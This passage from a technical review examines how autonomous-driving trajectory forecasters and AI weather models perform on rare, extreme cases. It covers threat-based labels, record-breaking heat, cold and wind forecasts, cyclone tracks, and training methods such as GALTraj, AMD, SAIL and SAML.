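The three project annotators were fairly consistent, agreeing in 79% of cases with a Fleiss' kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.71. Two outside annotators agreed less, as did two of the three project annotators before they received guidance with more examples. The labels therefore reflect a trained standard of caution, which an ordinary driver may not share.

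For a single planner, larger displacement went with more threats, especially for the largest errors. Errors measured over five seconds predicted threats better than errors over three, because many threats become visible only once the car has committed to a route. The relation was weaker across planners. WOD-E2E's human rating, which scores a path by its closeness to a few paths that people have rated, predicted threats less well than displacement did. Even among the paths with the highest ratings, 40% added a threat. In one scene, RAP's path received a perfect rating although it crept into a junction with crossing traffic while the human driver stayed still for five seconds.

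The researchers also argue that a good measure should find the same hard scenes for different planners. The table shows how many of RAP's worst scenes were also among Poutine's worst. The last column gives the overlap we would expect by chance, calculated from the sizes of the sets.

| How the scenes were chosen | RAP's scenes shared with Poutine | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement, worst 3% | 1 of 5 (20%) | 3% |
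| Displacement, worst 10% | 9 of 16 (56%) | 11% |
| Displacement, worst 50% | 46 of 76 (61%) | 50% |
| Human rating, worst 10% | 4 of 16 (25%) | 11% |
| Human rating, worst 50% | 53 of 76 (70%) | 50% |
| Threat labels | 46 of 63 (73%) | 53% |

Threat labels have only a small advantage over displacement and ratings when all three measures cover about half of the scenes. Sun and colleagues conclude from the 73% overlap that threat labels identify hard scenes more reliably. They acknowledge that the overlap depends on the threshold, but object that the other two measures reach a similar overlap only when they cover about half of the scenes, which is no longer a tail. The threat labels also cover about half, 63 scenes for RAP and 80 for Poutine, so the fair comparison is with the worst 50% by the other measures. The advantage also depends on which model's scenes are used as the base, since the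 46 shared scenes are 73% of RAP's but 58% of Poutine's. The overlap for the worst 10% by displacement is much higher relative to chance, although it rests on nine scenes.

The researchers tested whether displacement or ratings could be used to find the threats directly by comparing the worst half of scenes under each measure with the threat labels. They found only limited overlap in both cases. This is evidence against using either measure in place of threat labels in general, but we can infer little from it about the worst 1% or 5% that forecasting papers usually report.

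### From planned paths to forecasts of others

The study scores paths that the automated car itself would drive, so an error in one can be directly dangerous. An error in a forecast of another road user matters only if it changes what the automated car does. For example, a badly wrong forecast for a car behind a concrete barrier may have no effect on safety. The 65% figure therefore does not measure how often forecasts are dangerous. Many of the threat types, such as running a red light, also describe the automated car's own driving.

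The direction of an error matters in driving forecasts too, because a predicted path half a metre too far to one side can put a cyclist outside the automated car's lane when she is really inside it. The labelling method could also be used here with one change. Researchers could run the same planner once with the forecast and once with the true future, then ask annotators whether the plan based on the forecast adds a threat compared with the one based on the true future. This would also catch forecasts that are too cautious and make the car brake for no reason. It would also take account of the weights on the predicted paths, because a good path with a tiny weight may not affect the plan.

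### What a tail score needs beside it

A report on tail performance should name the model used to rank the cases, state whether that model is also among those compared, and include the list of cases. Otherwise readers can't tell whether two papers used the same test. *SAIL* says it ranked cases by Trajectron++'s errors, but its scores for a modified Trajectron++ on ETH-UCY are identical to those from Wang and colleagues, who ranked cases by the modified version's errors. If the two lists of cases differ, *SAIL*'s own score isn't comparable with the older scores listed beside it.

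The report should also state the forecast length, the number of predicted paths, and whether the error is measured on the best path or the most likely one. MTR's final error on its own worst 1% of nuScenes cases is 35.3 m in the ensemble paper, which scores the most likely path, and 21.7 m in *SAIL*, which scores the best of five.

Readers also need to know how much results vary between repeated training runs and how many cases are in the tail, since 1% of 151 scenes is one or two. The average over the remaining cases shows whether ordinary forecasts got worse, and value-at-risk or a threshold measure shows whether large errors have moved elsewhere. For any claim about safety, the report should add a measure of danger on the same cases, calculated for both the forecasts and the paths that people actually took.

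## The dispute over record-breaking weather

Weather researchers can select hard cases by what happened rather than by a model's error, for example by keeping only the times when the weather broke a local record. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) did this for land areas worldwide and concluded that learned weather models have a structural problem with extrapolation. Two replies from October 2026 dispute this conclusion.

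### A record for every place and month

The original study defines records separately for each variable, grid cell and calendar month. For each cell, the researchers found the highest temperature in ERA5 for a given month, such as August, between 1979 and 2017. Any higher August temperature in a test year counts as a heat record. They defined cold and wind records in the same way. On land outside Antarctica, 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. Each record is one cell at one time, either midnight or noon UTC, so a single heatwave can contribute thousands. Even so, heat records made up about 0.09% of all cases that year.

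The researchers compared GraphCast, FuXi and a third learned model, Pangu-Weather, which each produce a single forecast instead of an ensemble, with HRES, ECMWF's single high-resolution forecast from its physics-based model. Over all cases in 2020, GraphCast and FuXi had lower root mean square errors than HRES for temperature at most lead times, and all three learned models did better on wind. For record-breaking events alone, HRES had the lowest error for heat, cold and wind at almost all lead times, and its advantage was largest in the first few days of the forecast. The pattern was the same in 2018 and across seasons and climate zones.

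The learned models' errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which a record was broken. Their forecasts were too cool for heat records, too warm for cold records and too calm for wind records. HRES's errors grew much less, and for cold records hardly at all. The learned models also forecast too few records. Zhang and colleagues argue that the forecasts behave as if they had a soft cap near the most extreme local value in training, whereas the laws of physics impose no such cap. They expected probabilistic models to have similar trouble because these models train on the same data.

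### Why the best forecast looks too cautious on record days

A model's errors can grow with the margin by which a record is broken even if nothing caps its forecasts. Suppose that ten days begin with weather that no forecaster could tell apart, and that the temperatures that follow are 34, 36, 36, 38, 38, 38, 38, 40, 40 and 42 °C. The old record is 39 °C, so three of the days break it. The single forecast that minimises squared error is the mean, 38 °C.

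The table compares it with a bold forecast that is always 40 °C and with a single simulated run. The run perfectly simulates one possible course of the weather, so it's equally likely to produce any of the ten temperatures. The table gives its errors averaged over all possible runs.

| Forecast | RMSE, all ten days (°C) | RMSE, record days (°C) | Average bias, record days (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
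| Mean (38 °C) | 2.2 | 2.8 | −2.7 |
| Bold (40 °C) | 3.0 | 1.2 | −0.7 |
| Single simulated run | 3.1 | 3.6 | −2.7 |

The bold forecast is worse than the mean over all ten days but much better on the record days, because selecting only those days leaves out the ones when the forecast was too hot. A forecaster judged only on record days can therefore score better by exaggerating every day. Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma.

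The mean forecast's bias also grows with the margin. It is 2.7 °C too low on days that beat the record by at least 1 °C, and 4 °C too low on the day that beats it by 3 °C. The bias grows even though no other single forecast has a lower expected squared error and the example requires no extrapolation. *Beyond the record*, one of the two replies, makes this point about the growing errors in the original study.

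### A mean against a single run

The other reply is by Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*. They argue that the original comparison confuses the kind of forecast with its quality. Training on squared error makes a learned model forecast a mean, while HRES simulates one possible course of the weather. They report that HRES forecast higher temperatures than the mean of the physics-based ensemble, IFS-ENS, for more than 80% of the heat records set in 2022. HRES also had a much lower error on those records than the ensemble mean. Both forecasts come from ECMWF's physics-based system, so an average can do badly on records even when no learned model is involved.

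But this argument explains less than they claim. In the example, the single run has the same bias on record days as the mean, and a larger error, because its ups and downs don't coincide with the real ones. Selecting record days favours forecasts that are generally high, whether or not they vary much. If HRES were another draw from the same distribution as the ensemble, it would be above the ensemble mean in roughly half of the record cases, but it is above it in 80%.

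HRES must therefore differ from the ensemble in some other way, and resolution is a likely candidate. The ensemble's grid spacing in 2022 was about 18 km, according to Chalumeau and colleagues, while HRES used about 9 km. Wessel and colleagues identified the records using HRES-fc0, the starting states of the HRES forecasts, which have the same fine grid. So HRES may have matched local details, such as valleys and coastlines, that the ensemble could not represent.

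Zhang and colleagues checked for the forecaster's dilemma. They counted false alarms as well as missed records, and made each model's forecasts bolder or more cautious by adding a multiple of their standard deviation. When HRES and GraphCast caught the same share of records, HRES had fewer false alarms. HRES also had the lower error in cases where both it and the operational version of GraphCast forecast a record. These checks make it less likely that HRES did better only because its forecasts were bolder.

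### Two versions of what happened

Most grid cells have no thermometer, so researchers need a reconstruction of the weather to score the forecasts. Zhang and colleagues followed common practice: they scored the learned models against ERA5, which the models had trained on, and scored HRES against HRES-fc0. In the main comparison they also used ERA5 to decide which cases were records. This tends to select cases where ERA5 is too high as well as those where the weather itself was extreme. HRES-fc0 was slightly milder on those heat and cold records, so HRES had a slightly easier target.

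The false-alarm check has a related problem, because false alarms are easier to avoid when the event is more common. In 2020, HRES-fc0 broke the old ERA5 wind records more than six times as often as ERA5 did, and the cold records more than three times as often. For heat, the two counts were nearly equal, so the check is more convincing there.

The researchers also compared HRES with the operational versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, using HRES-fc0 both to identify the records and to measure each model's error. HRES still had the lowest error, but the comparison may favour it because HRES-fc0 comes from the same forecasting system.

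To separate these effects, *Beyond the record* revisits the 2020 forecasts and varies the dataset used to identify records independently of the dataset used to measure errors. For heat and cold records identified with ERA5, all three learned models had lower errors than HRES two days ahead when the forecasts were compared with ERA5. When the same forecasts of the same records were compared with HRES-fc0, HRES had the lowest error. The original result for temperature therefore depends heavily on which reconstruction is closer to the truth.

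The result for wind is more robust. HRES had the lowest error on observed wind records for every combination of datasets and at every lead time in the new test. However, when both HRES and a learned model forecast a wind record, the learned models did better when scored against ERA5. The new test isn't an exact repetition, because it used a coarser grid (1.5° instead of 0.25°), which smooths local peaks, and took the old records from 1979–2019.

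### Probabilistic forecasts of the heat of 2022

Wessel and colleagues propose comparing ensembles with other ensembles. They tested two learned models from Google DeepMind, WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2, against IFS-ENS on heat over land in 2022, up to five days ahead. WeatherGen is the operational version of GenCast. WeatherNext 2 is based on FGN, a newer model that combines four separately trained networks and randomly varies their parameters to produce different forecasts. They also included a version of IFS-ENS with a standard statistical correction that they had fitted to its forecasts from 2018 and 2019.

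Their main score for whether a record falls is the Brier score. If p is the probability the forecast gives to a record, and o is 1 if the record falls and 0 if it doesn't, the score for one case is

$$\text{BS}=(p-o)^2.$$

Lower scores are better, and the average covers all cases, including those without a record. In the ten-day example, a forecaster who always gives the correct 30% chance of a record has an average score of 0.21. Always ruling out a record gives 0.30, and always predicting one gives 0.70, so exaggerating no longer improves the score.

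The table shows the improvement in this score over IFS-ENS three days ahead and, across all lead times, the share of records that were hotter than every ensemble member. The last column is the number of records that occurred divided by the number the forecasts implied.

| Forecast | Brier improvement | Records above every member | Observed / forecast records |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFS-ENS | – | 39–45% | 1.48 |
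| IFS-ENS, corrected | 14% | 9–16% | 0.72 |
| WeatherGen | 21% | 11–21% | about 0.95 |
| WeatherNext 2 | 24% | 9–17% | about 0.97 |

Four and a half days before London's record heat on 19 July 2022, the learned ensembles and IFS-ENS, a physics-based ensemble, gave similar forecasts. But at 36 hours and again at 12 hours ahead, every raw IFS-ENS member was below the temperature London reached, while the learned ensembles still gave that temperature a substantial probability.

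The share of missed records is a weaker basis for ranking the models than the Brier score, because it covers only cases where a record fell. An ensemble that forecasts too many records will miss few of those that occur. The corrected IFS-ENS misses about as few records as WeatherNext 2, but it forecasts far more than occur, and its Brier score is worse than WeatherNext 2's. WeatherNext 2 also had 64 members to IFS-ENS's 50, which slightly lowers the chance that a record exceeds all of their forecasts.

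WeatherNext 2 improved on the Brier score of IFS-ENS by 23% for temperatures above the 90th percentile and by 24% for records. If learned models generally failed beyond local records, we might expect a smaller improvement for records. However, the tendency of IFS-ENS to forecast too few hot extremes got worse towards the records, so WeatherNext 2 could have kept its advantage even if its own forecasts got worse too.

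These figures use HRES-fc0 as the truth, the same dataset Google DeepMind had used to fine-tune both learned models. For 2022, HRES-fc0 has 795,818 heat records and ERA5 has 622,799, but only 317,268 appear in both. With ERA5 as the truth, IFS-ENS had better Brier scores for records than both learned models three days ahead, at midnight UTC. Twelve hours later in the forecast, when it was daytime over most land, the learned models did better.

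To help settle the dispute, the forecasts were checked against observations from 5,778 weather stations. None of the learned models had trained directly on the station data, although both reconstructions use station observations. WeatherNext 2 improved the Brier score for record-breaking weather at the stations by 10% at three days and 19% at three and a half days. The advantage therefore also appears in direct measurements, but at three days it was less than half the 24% in the main result. The learned ensembles entirely missed about half of the station records, while IFS-ENS missed 62–63%. Some misses are inevitable because a forecast for a grid cell can't capture conditions at a single station.

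### Further beyond the record, and for cold and wind

Heat is only one of the three types of record in the original study. *Beyond the record* covers all three, also for 2022, and compares IFS-ENS with four learned ensembles: WeatherNext 2, ArchesWeatherGen, U-Cast and GenCast-mini, a small version of GenCast. Its measure of how far a value x exceeds the old record r is

$$d=\frac{x-r}{s},$$

where s is the standard deviation of that month's highest values over the years 1979–2021. A depth of 2 therefore means two standard deviations beyond the record. For cold records, the sign is reversed and s comes from the lowest values.

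The main score is the CRPS restricted to values beyond a threshold u:

$$\int_u^\infty\big[F(z)-\mathbf{1}\{x\le z\}\big]^2\,dz.$$

Here F(z) is the forecast probability of a value no higher than z, and the second term is 1 if x ≤ z and 0 otherwise. Like the Brier score, this score penalises false alarms, but it also reflects how far the forecast was from the actual value beyond the threshold.

Scored against ERA5, all four learned ensembles beat IFS-ENS on heat two days ahead, by 18% to 34% at the old record and by 55% to 62% at a depth of 2. Much of the gap at that depth comes from false alarms by IFS-ENS, which implied about eight times as many exceedances as ERA5 contained. The wider margin therefore doesn't mean that the learned ensembles get better at forecasting heat as it becomes more extreme. At the old record, about 99% of WeatherNext 2's improvement over IFS-ENS came from cases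 where no record fell, and it was hardly any better when records did fall.

These false alarms seem to contradict the finding that IFS-ENS forecasts too few heat records. The choice of which reconstruction to treat as the truth probably explains much of the discrepancy. Over land and sea together, heat exceeds a depth of 2 in seven times as many grid cells in HRES-fc0 as in ERA5. IFS-ENS comes from the same forecasting system as HRES-fc0, so some of its false alarms may reflect differences between the two reconstructions rather than bad forecasts.

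Cold records provide better evidence. In forecasts made two days ahead, at a depth of 2, all four learned ensembles had lower losses than IFS-ENS on the cases where the temperature went that low. WeatherNext 2's average loss was 0.38 °C, compared with 0.74 °C for IFS-ENS. Only 203 cases reached this depth, and neighbouring cells may belong to the same cold spell, so there may be fewer independent events. There were only 28 cases for heat.

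Learned ensembles can beat IFS-ENS beyond local wind records, but less consistently than for temperature. At the old record, three of them beat IFS-ENS at every lead time, while GenCast-mini did worse. At a depth of 2 and a lead time of ten days, only ArchesWeatherGen still had an advantage.

Zhang and colleagues don't appear to have published a response to either reply.

### Were the records outside the training data?

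A more accurate forecast of a record is evidence of extrapolation only if the model had not trained on anything similar. The table compares the date each model's training data ends with the test year and the period that defines the old records.

| Test | Model | Training data end | Test year | Old records from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Pangu-Weather | 2017 | 2018, 2020 | 1979–2017 |
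| | FuXi | 2017 | 2020 | 1979–2017 |
| | GraphCast, for 2018 | 2017 | 2018 | 1979–2017 |
| | GraphCast, for 2020 | 2019 | 2020 | 1979–2017 |
| | GraphCast, operational | 2021 | 2020 | 1979–2017 |
| Wessel and colleagues | WeatherGen, WeatherNext 2 | 2021 | 2022 | 1979–2017 |
| *Beyond the record* | GenCast-mini | 2018 | 2022 | 1979–2021 |
| | ArchesWeatherGen, U-Cast | 2019 | 2022 | 1979–2021 |
| | WeatherNext 2 | 2021 | 2022 | 1979–2021 |

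Google DeepMind fine-tuned the operational version of GraphCast on HRES-fc0 data from 2016 to 2021, so it had already trained on the weather of 2020, including the records. It still did worse than HRES on those records, and its errors grew with the margin by which a record was broken, as they did for the other learned models. This pattern therefore can't by itself show that a model fails because an event is unprecedented. Smoothing could produce it, and so could having too few examples of extreme weather.

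*Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025) introduced FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2. Its developers used 2022 as the validation year, then trained the final version on data through 2022 and tested it on 2023. If the heat test had used that version, the model would already have trained on the weather it was asked to forecast. However, according to *Beyond the record*, the archived forecasts for 2022 come from a version trained only through 2021. Wessel and colleagues probably used the same forecasts. The developers may still have made design choices that happened to suit 2022, which could slightly improve the model's results for that year.

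WeatherGen has a similar cutoff. Alet and colleagues report that each year's archived forecasts come from a version fine-tuned only on data from before that year. But both models had trained on data from 2018–2021, and the old records in the heat test did not cover those years. Some of the test's 2022 records may therefore have been lower than temperatures in the training data for the same place and month. The 1979–2021 baseline avoids this problem.

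A temperature higher than any in one grid cell's training years can still be ordinary elsewhere in the world. When Britain first reached 40 °C in July 2022, the temperature was new for Britain but ordinary for parts of India in May. In a stable climate, a cell's test year would have a one-in-40 chance of setting the highest August temperature when added to the 39 years from 1979 to 2017. Over all twelve months, an average cell would set about 0.3 monthly heat records in the test year, and warming raises this number. Such records are therefore common across the map, though rare in any one cell.

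A model may forecast a local record by translocation, drawing on similar weather elsewhere in its training data. Zhang and colleagues count a case as out of distribution when at least one variable is outside its training range for that grid cell and month. This definition doesn't account for translocation, and it depends on the outcome rather than the model's input. A forecast made two days before a record may start from weather that is well represented in the training data.

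The transfer may fail if a heatwave combines familiar temperatures with unfamiliar soil moisture, terrain or winds. None of these tests measures how close each record was to the global training data, so they show how well the models forecast local records but not how well the models extrapolate. Wessel and colleagues accept that their results don't rule out limits on extrapolation, and recommend experiments that leave extreme events out of the training data.

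### Better positions, weak winds

Chalumeau and colleagues tested learned ensembles on another kind of extreme weather, tropical cyclones. They used 178 cyclones that reached hurricane strength, 125 from 2021–2023 and 53 from 2025. For each one, they started 15-day forecasts about 12 hours before the first official wind report.

They scored the position forecasts by smoothing each ensemble's storm positions into a probability map and taking the negative logarithm of the density at the storm's actual location, so lower is better. An ensemble that correctly splits between two possible tracks can score well this way, whereas measuring the distance from its average position would penalise it.

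FGN scored better than IFS-ENS on about 90% of the 41 cyclones from 2025 that the researchers kept for this comparison. Its average score was 12.13, against 13.06 for IFS-ENS (lower is better), so it typically gave about 2.5 times the probability density to the storm's actual position. The operational version of GenCast beat IFS-ENS on 78% of the 2025 storms. The version of GenCast trained only on ERA5 beat IFS-ENS on 68% of 106 storms from 2021–2023.

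At short and intermediate lead times, FGN and GenCast both underestimated maximum winds relative to HRES-fc0, while the average bias of IFS-ENS stayed below 10%. The two learned models' cyclones were closer in strength to those in ERA5, which understates peak winds, even though both models had been fine-tuned on the stronger storms in HRES-fc0. The researchers suggest that the earlier training on ERA5 still influences the models, but they didn't test this by changing the training data.

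The learned ensembles also had too little spread. In a well-calibrated ensemble of 49 members, the true wind should be above every member about 2% of the time and below every member equally often. With FGN and GenCast, both happened too often at intermediate lead times, and the wind was above the whole ensemble more often than below it. A coastal town relying on these forecasts might know the storm's path but underestimate how strong its winds could be. IFS-ENS had too much spread at short and intermediate lead times.

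This is good evidence that learned ensembles can forecast where rare and dangerous storms will go, but it doesn't show that they can extrapolate, because the training data contain many cyclones of hurricane strength. Good tracks would be weak evidence of extrapolation anyway, because the FourCastNet models trained without strong cyclones predicted tracks about as well as the others did. The weak winds in the new test could come from a limit on extrapolation, from smoothing or from the weak storms in ERA5, and the test can't separate these causes.

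Storm selection matters here too, because the test includes only cyclones that really formed. Measuring how many false alarms each model produces would require including periods without cyclones. The researchers also scored a storm's position only if at least ten members from each model contained the storm at five or more of the same lead times, which excluded 12 of the 53 storms from 2025. Members without the storm don't count towards the score. These exclusions probably didn't create FGN's advantage, since on average 79% of its members contained the right storm, compared with 66% for IFS-ENS.

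The advantage may not extend to every learned ensemble either. Chalumeau and colleagues cite another benchmark, TCBench, in which a physics-based US ensemble forecast cyclone tracks better than the learned ensembles. TCBench used different models, seasons and scores, so the two rankings aren't directly comparable.

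## What reduces the failures: training methods, more data and synthetic rare events

How to fix a model's failure on rare cases depends on whether the training data include examples of them. If there are a few, a different training method may help the model learn more from them, and further recordings may add others. If there are none, the only options are to record such an event elsewhere or simulate one.

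### Making variants of the cases a model gets wrong

Resampling repeats the same rare scenes, which a network can memorise. GALTraj, the training method from Park and colleagues, makes new variants of them instead:

1. Train the forecaster in the usual way for two-thirds of the planned epochs (passes through the training data). Earlier than that, it is hard to tell the rare cases from the many others that the model still gets wrong.
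2. In each later epoch, note every road user whose minADE exceeds a threshold. The training program has already calculated the errors, so this step costs almost nothing.
3. Divide the road users in those scenes into the badly forecast ones, those that interact strongly with them, and everyone else.
4. Generate new futures for all of them with a diffusion model, a traffic simulator that removes random noise step by step, as StormGen does for rain.
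5. Move the start of the forecast later by a random amount, so that some of the generated movement becomes part of the past that the forecaster receives.
6. Add the variants to the training data, train for another epoch and return to step 2, searching only the original scenes for failures.

A diffusion model that has learned from ordinary traffic will mostly produce ordinary traffic, so the fourth step needs some care. For a badly forecast road user, the program doesn't start from pure noise. It takes the recorded future, adds a limited amount of noise and lets the model remove it. If the full process has K steps, generation starts with

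$$K^*=\lambda K$$

steps left, where λ is 0.25 for badly forecast road users, 0.6 for those that interact with them and 1 for everyone else.

Suppose K is 100 and the forecaster has failed on a car making a U-turn. The car's path goes through only the last 25 steps, so it remains a U-turn with a slightly different shape. The path of a cyclist waiting for the car goes through 60 steps and can change more. A van at the far end of the street gets all 100 steps and can do anything that is plausible under the simulator. Two penalties keep road users like the van on the road and away from the others.

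The fifth step also makes the task easier. According to Park and colleagues' supplement, the program draws a number δ from an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.5 and moves the start by 4δ/(1 + δ) seconds. Half of these shifts are longer than about one second, the length of the observed past in WOMD. In those variants, the U-turn may already have begun when the forecast starts. The network is therefore trained to recognise a manoeuvre in progress, which is easier than predicting one before it begins.

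The table shows the results on validation scenes. The hard cases are those on which a forecaster with the usual training did worst.

| Forecaster and dataset | Hard cases | minADE on hard cases (m) | Change | minFDE on all cases (m) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QCNet, WOMD | 1% | 4.81 → 3.43 | −29% | 0.654 → 0.558 | −15% |
| QCNet, Argoverse 2 | 1% | 4.47 → 3.76 | −16% | 0.545 → 0.524 | −4% |
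| QCNet, nuScenes | 1% | 12.59 → 8.53 | −32% | 1.691 → 1.513 | −11% |
| MTR, WOMD | 1% | 7.71 → 5.87 | −24% | 0.806 → 0.773 | −4% |
| MTR, nuScenes | 5% | 6.54 → 4.11 | −37% | 2.174 → 2.098 | −3% |

This table omits the paper's most striking figure, a fall in error from 7.38 to 2.29 m on the worst 1%, because it comes from the WOMD training scenes and so doesn't measure how well QCNet handles new cases. Park and colleagues used it to check that the network has the capacity to fit rare and common cases together.

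Choosing hard cases by the old model's errors favours any new model, but this bias can't explain much of the improvement here. QCNet's value-at-risk on WOMD, which is calculated from each model's own errors, fell by 28%, nearly as much as the error on the fixed list of hard cases. The share of errors above 5 m fell from 0.42% to 0.22%.

The nuScenes results need a different caveat, because that dataset is too small to train the diffusion model and the researchers instead used the one they had trained on WOMD, which is much larger. The variants may therefore have added information about driving that the models with the usual training didn't have.

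To find out which parts of the method matter, Park and colleagues removed them in turn and retrained QCNet on WOMD.

| Training | Value-at-risk, α = 0.999 (m) | Errors above 5 m | minFDE, all cases (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 8.42 | 0.42% | 0.654 |
| Variants from pure noise, no penalties, no time shift or new weights | 7.91 | 0.38% | 0.612 |
| Full method, but all variants from pure noise | 7.56 | 0.34% | 0.586 |
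| Full method, but no road or collision penalties | 6.52 | 0.26% | 0.601 |
| Full method, but no time shift or new weights | 6.49 | 0.28% | 0.604 |
| Full method | 6.05 | 0.22% | 0.558 |

Staying close to the recorded manoeuvre matters most for the largest errors. Without it, the program starts from the right scenes but replaces the rare behaviour with more common behaviour, and most of the benefit disappears. The penalties matter more for the average error, perhaps because the network learns nothing useful about ordinary traffic from cars that drive through each other.

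GALTraj adds at most 36% to the time per training epoch and does not slow forecasting. Its main limitation is that it needs a recorded example to vary, so it cannot find a failed forecast of a U-turn if no car in the data makes one.

Some of the failures it does find involve ordinary movement. In the supplement, badly forecast road users tended to move faster and change direction more than others, but many did neither, and the scenes around them were about as crowded as other scenes. A developer who searched the data only for sharp turns and high speeds would have missed these cases.

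### Separating rare cases inside the network

AMD, from Rao and colleagues, develops the contrastive loss of Makansi and colleagues in two stages.

The program alters each recorded past, for example by shifting it, hiding some of its points or keeping only part of it. The network learns to give the altered and original versions similar representations, and to keep these apart from the most similar representations of other cases. At intervals during training, k-means sorts the representations into clusters, and another loss term pulls members of the same cluster together. This term is weighted so that the largest clusters don't dominate.

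The clusters replace Kalman difficulty as the basis for grouping cases. A sharp left turn and an emergency stop may be equally difficult, but they need different forecasts, so there is little reason to represent them similarly.

*SAIL* describes a successor to AMD that chooses how to alter each training case based on its forecast error, collision risk and how jerky the movement is. For example, it may simplify the path of a swerving car but shift the path of a car close to a collision. The network also learns to estimate these three measures, which encourages it to represent them. Training gives more weight to pairs in the same cluster whose representations are still far apart.

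The table gives errors for forecasts two seconds ahead on nuScenes. The hardest 1% were selected using the modified Trajectron++. FEND is the earlier contrastive method from Wang and colleagues.

| Method | Hardest 1%, minADE / minFDE (m) | Cases outside the hardest 5%, minADE / minFDE (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Modified Trajectron++ | 1.73 / 4.43 | 0.16 / 0.26 |
| With the original contrastive loss | 1.28 / 2.85 | 0.15 / 0.24 |
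| FEND | 1.21 / 2.50 | 0.14 / 0.20 |
| AMD | 1.08 / 1.66 | 0.18 / 0.16 |
| *SAIL* | 1.02 / 1.58 | 0.16 / 0.19 |

AMD's final error is 34% lower than FEND's on the hardest 1% of cases. On ordinary cases, its final error is also lower, but its average error is 29% higher. This can happen because the path with the lowest final error isn't necessarily the one with the lowest average error.

*SAIL* also has a higher average error than FEND on ordinary cases. This more likely comes from other differences between the networks than from concentrating on rare cases, which is the paper's explanation, because the special training seems to help with ordinary cases too. When Rao and colleagues removed all of AMD's special training, the same network's average error on ordinary cases rose from 0.18 to 0.24 m, and its final error on the hardest 1% rose from 1.66 to 2.41 m. Removing any one part of *SAIL*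 likewise raised the error on both groups.

*SAIL*'s improvement over earlier work is smaller than it appears. The paper reports a final error 28.8% below the next best method on the hardest 1%, but it leaves AMD out of the comparison. *SAIL*'s error is only about 5% below AMD's, which is 1.66 m. In a separate comparison by type of manoeuvre, all twelve of *SAIL*'s errors for six-second forecasts match AMD's published errors to two decimal places. Two different models are unlikely to produce the same twelve numbers, so that comparison can't show that *SAIL* improves on AMD.

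### A rarity index and a memory

*Differentiable Semantic Meta-Learning Framework for Long-Tail Motion Forecasting in Autonomous Driving* (Rao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents SAML, a method that gives the forecaster an explicit estimate of how unusual a case is. SAML measures how abruptly the road user's speed and direction change, how sharply the path curves, how irregular the speed is, and how close other road users are to a collision. Small networks combine these features into a single number, the tail index. Because the index is a smooth function of its inputs, training can adjust it together with the rest of the forecaster, which isn't possible with a fixed list of hard cases.

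The forecaster also has a memory of typical representations, called prototypes, one for each of several kinds of movement. For a new case, it calculates a set of weights g over the prototypes and the case's similarity s to each of them. It then adjusts the weights:

$$g'=\lambda g+(1-\lambda)\,b_{\text{tail}},\qquad \lambda=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\gamma(\max s-\rho)}}.$$

Here ρ is a learned threshold, γ sets how abruptly the adjustment takes effect, and b_tail gives more weight to the prototypes of rare movements. When an input isn't similar to any prototype, the forecaster treats it as rare. Suppose γ is 10 and ρ is 0.5. If the closest prototype has a similarity of 0.8, λ is 0.95 and the original weights hardly change. If the closest has a similarity of only 0.2, λ is 0.05 and the forecaster relies almost entirely on the rare prototypes.

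The prototypes adapt through meta-learning, which trains a model to adjust quickly to a few new examples. An inner step moves the prototypes to fit the current cases better, and an outer loop trains the rest of the network to forecast accurately after that step.

SAML's tests on nuScenes and one of the tests in *SAIL* score each model on its own worst cases. The errors below are for six-second forecasts with five paths.

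| Model | minFDE, own worst 1% (m) | minFDE, all cases (m) |
|---|---|---|
| MTR | 21.69 | 2.61 |
| AMD | 18.47 | 2.39 |
| *SAIL* | 17.21 | 2.42 |
| SAML | 14.72 | 2.34 |
| SAML, half the training data | 19.33 | 2.56 |

SAML's error on its worst 1% of cases is 20% below AMD's, while their errors over all cases differ by only 2%. Without the weight adjustment, SAML's error on the worst 1% rose by 30.5%, to about 19.2 m, slightly worse than AMD's.

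The features in the tail index measure how abrupt, complex and dangerous a movement is, not how often it occurs, so a calm but unusual movement can get a low score. In one of SAML's published failures, a car reversed along a two-way road, but the model predicted that it would drive forwards. In another, a car stood at an angle as if about to back into a parking space. SAML predicted that it would reverse, but the driver moved forwards a little to straighten up. The model had responded to the car's unusual position, which was misleading. Better training might help with the first car, but the second car's past movement may have given no sign of what the driver would do.

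### Averaging several forecasters

Separately trained models tend to have different luck on rare cases. *Ensemble of Pre-Trained Models for Long-Tailed Trajectory Prediction* takes advantage of this without any new training. It takes the most likely path from each of MTR, Wayformer and AutoBot, and averages the three with weights c that reflect each model's confidence:

$$\hat{y}=\sum_i c_i\,\hat{y}_i,\qquad \sum_i c_i=1.$$

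On nuScenes, the average path had a final error 10% lower than that of MTR, the best single model. The error was 14% lower when each was scored on its own worst 1% of cases. On Argoverse 2, the error fell by 11% on the worst 1% of cases but by only 1% over all cases. Running all three models in sequence took 101 milliseconds per scene, compared with 64 for MTR.

These errors hide a serious problem. By the triangle inequality,

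$$\lVert \hat{y}-y\rVert\le\sum_i c_i\lVert \hat{y}_i-y\rVert,$$

so the average path can never be worse than the models are on average. Suppose two equally confident models forecast the oncoming van at the junction. One correctly predicts that it will turn left, and the other predicts a path that ends 15 m away. The average ends 7.5 m from the van. That halves the largest error and improves the tail score, but the automated car now expects a path that no driver would take. The paper shows real cases like this and lists them among the method's failures.

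Its suggested safeguard is a confidence score that falls when the models disagree:

$$c=\frac{1}{1+\det\Sigma},$$

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the three predicted positions. The determinant measures the area over which the positions spread, and it is zero whenever they lie on a straight line. If the models place a car 20, 35 and 60 m ahead on a straight road, they disagree about whether it will brake, yet the score is 1, its highest value. With only two models, the score is always 1. The largest eigenvalue of Σ, which measures the spread in the widest direction, would avoid this.

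### Half a million hours of driving

Better training can't make up for behaviour that the recordings barely contain. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025), from Waymo, is the largest published test of more data. It trained a family of models related to MotionLM on 447,000 hours of driving by human safety drivers, almost 800 times as much as WOMD contains. If both were random samples, a manoeuvre that occurs once in 1,000 hours would probably be missing from WOMD but appear about 450 times in the larger dataset.

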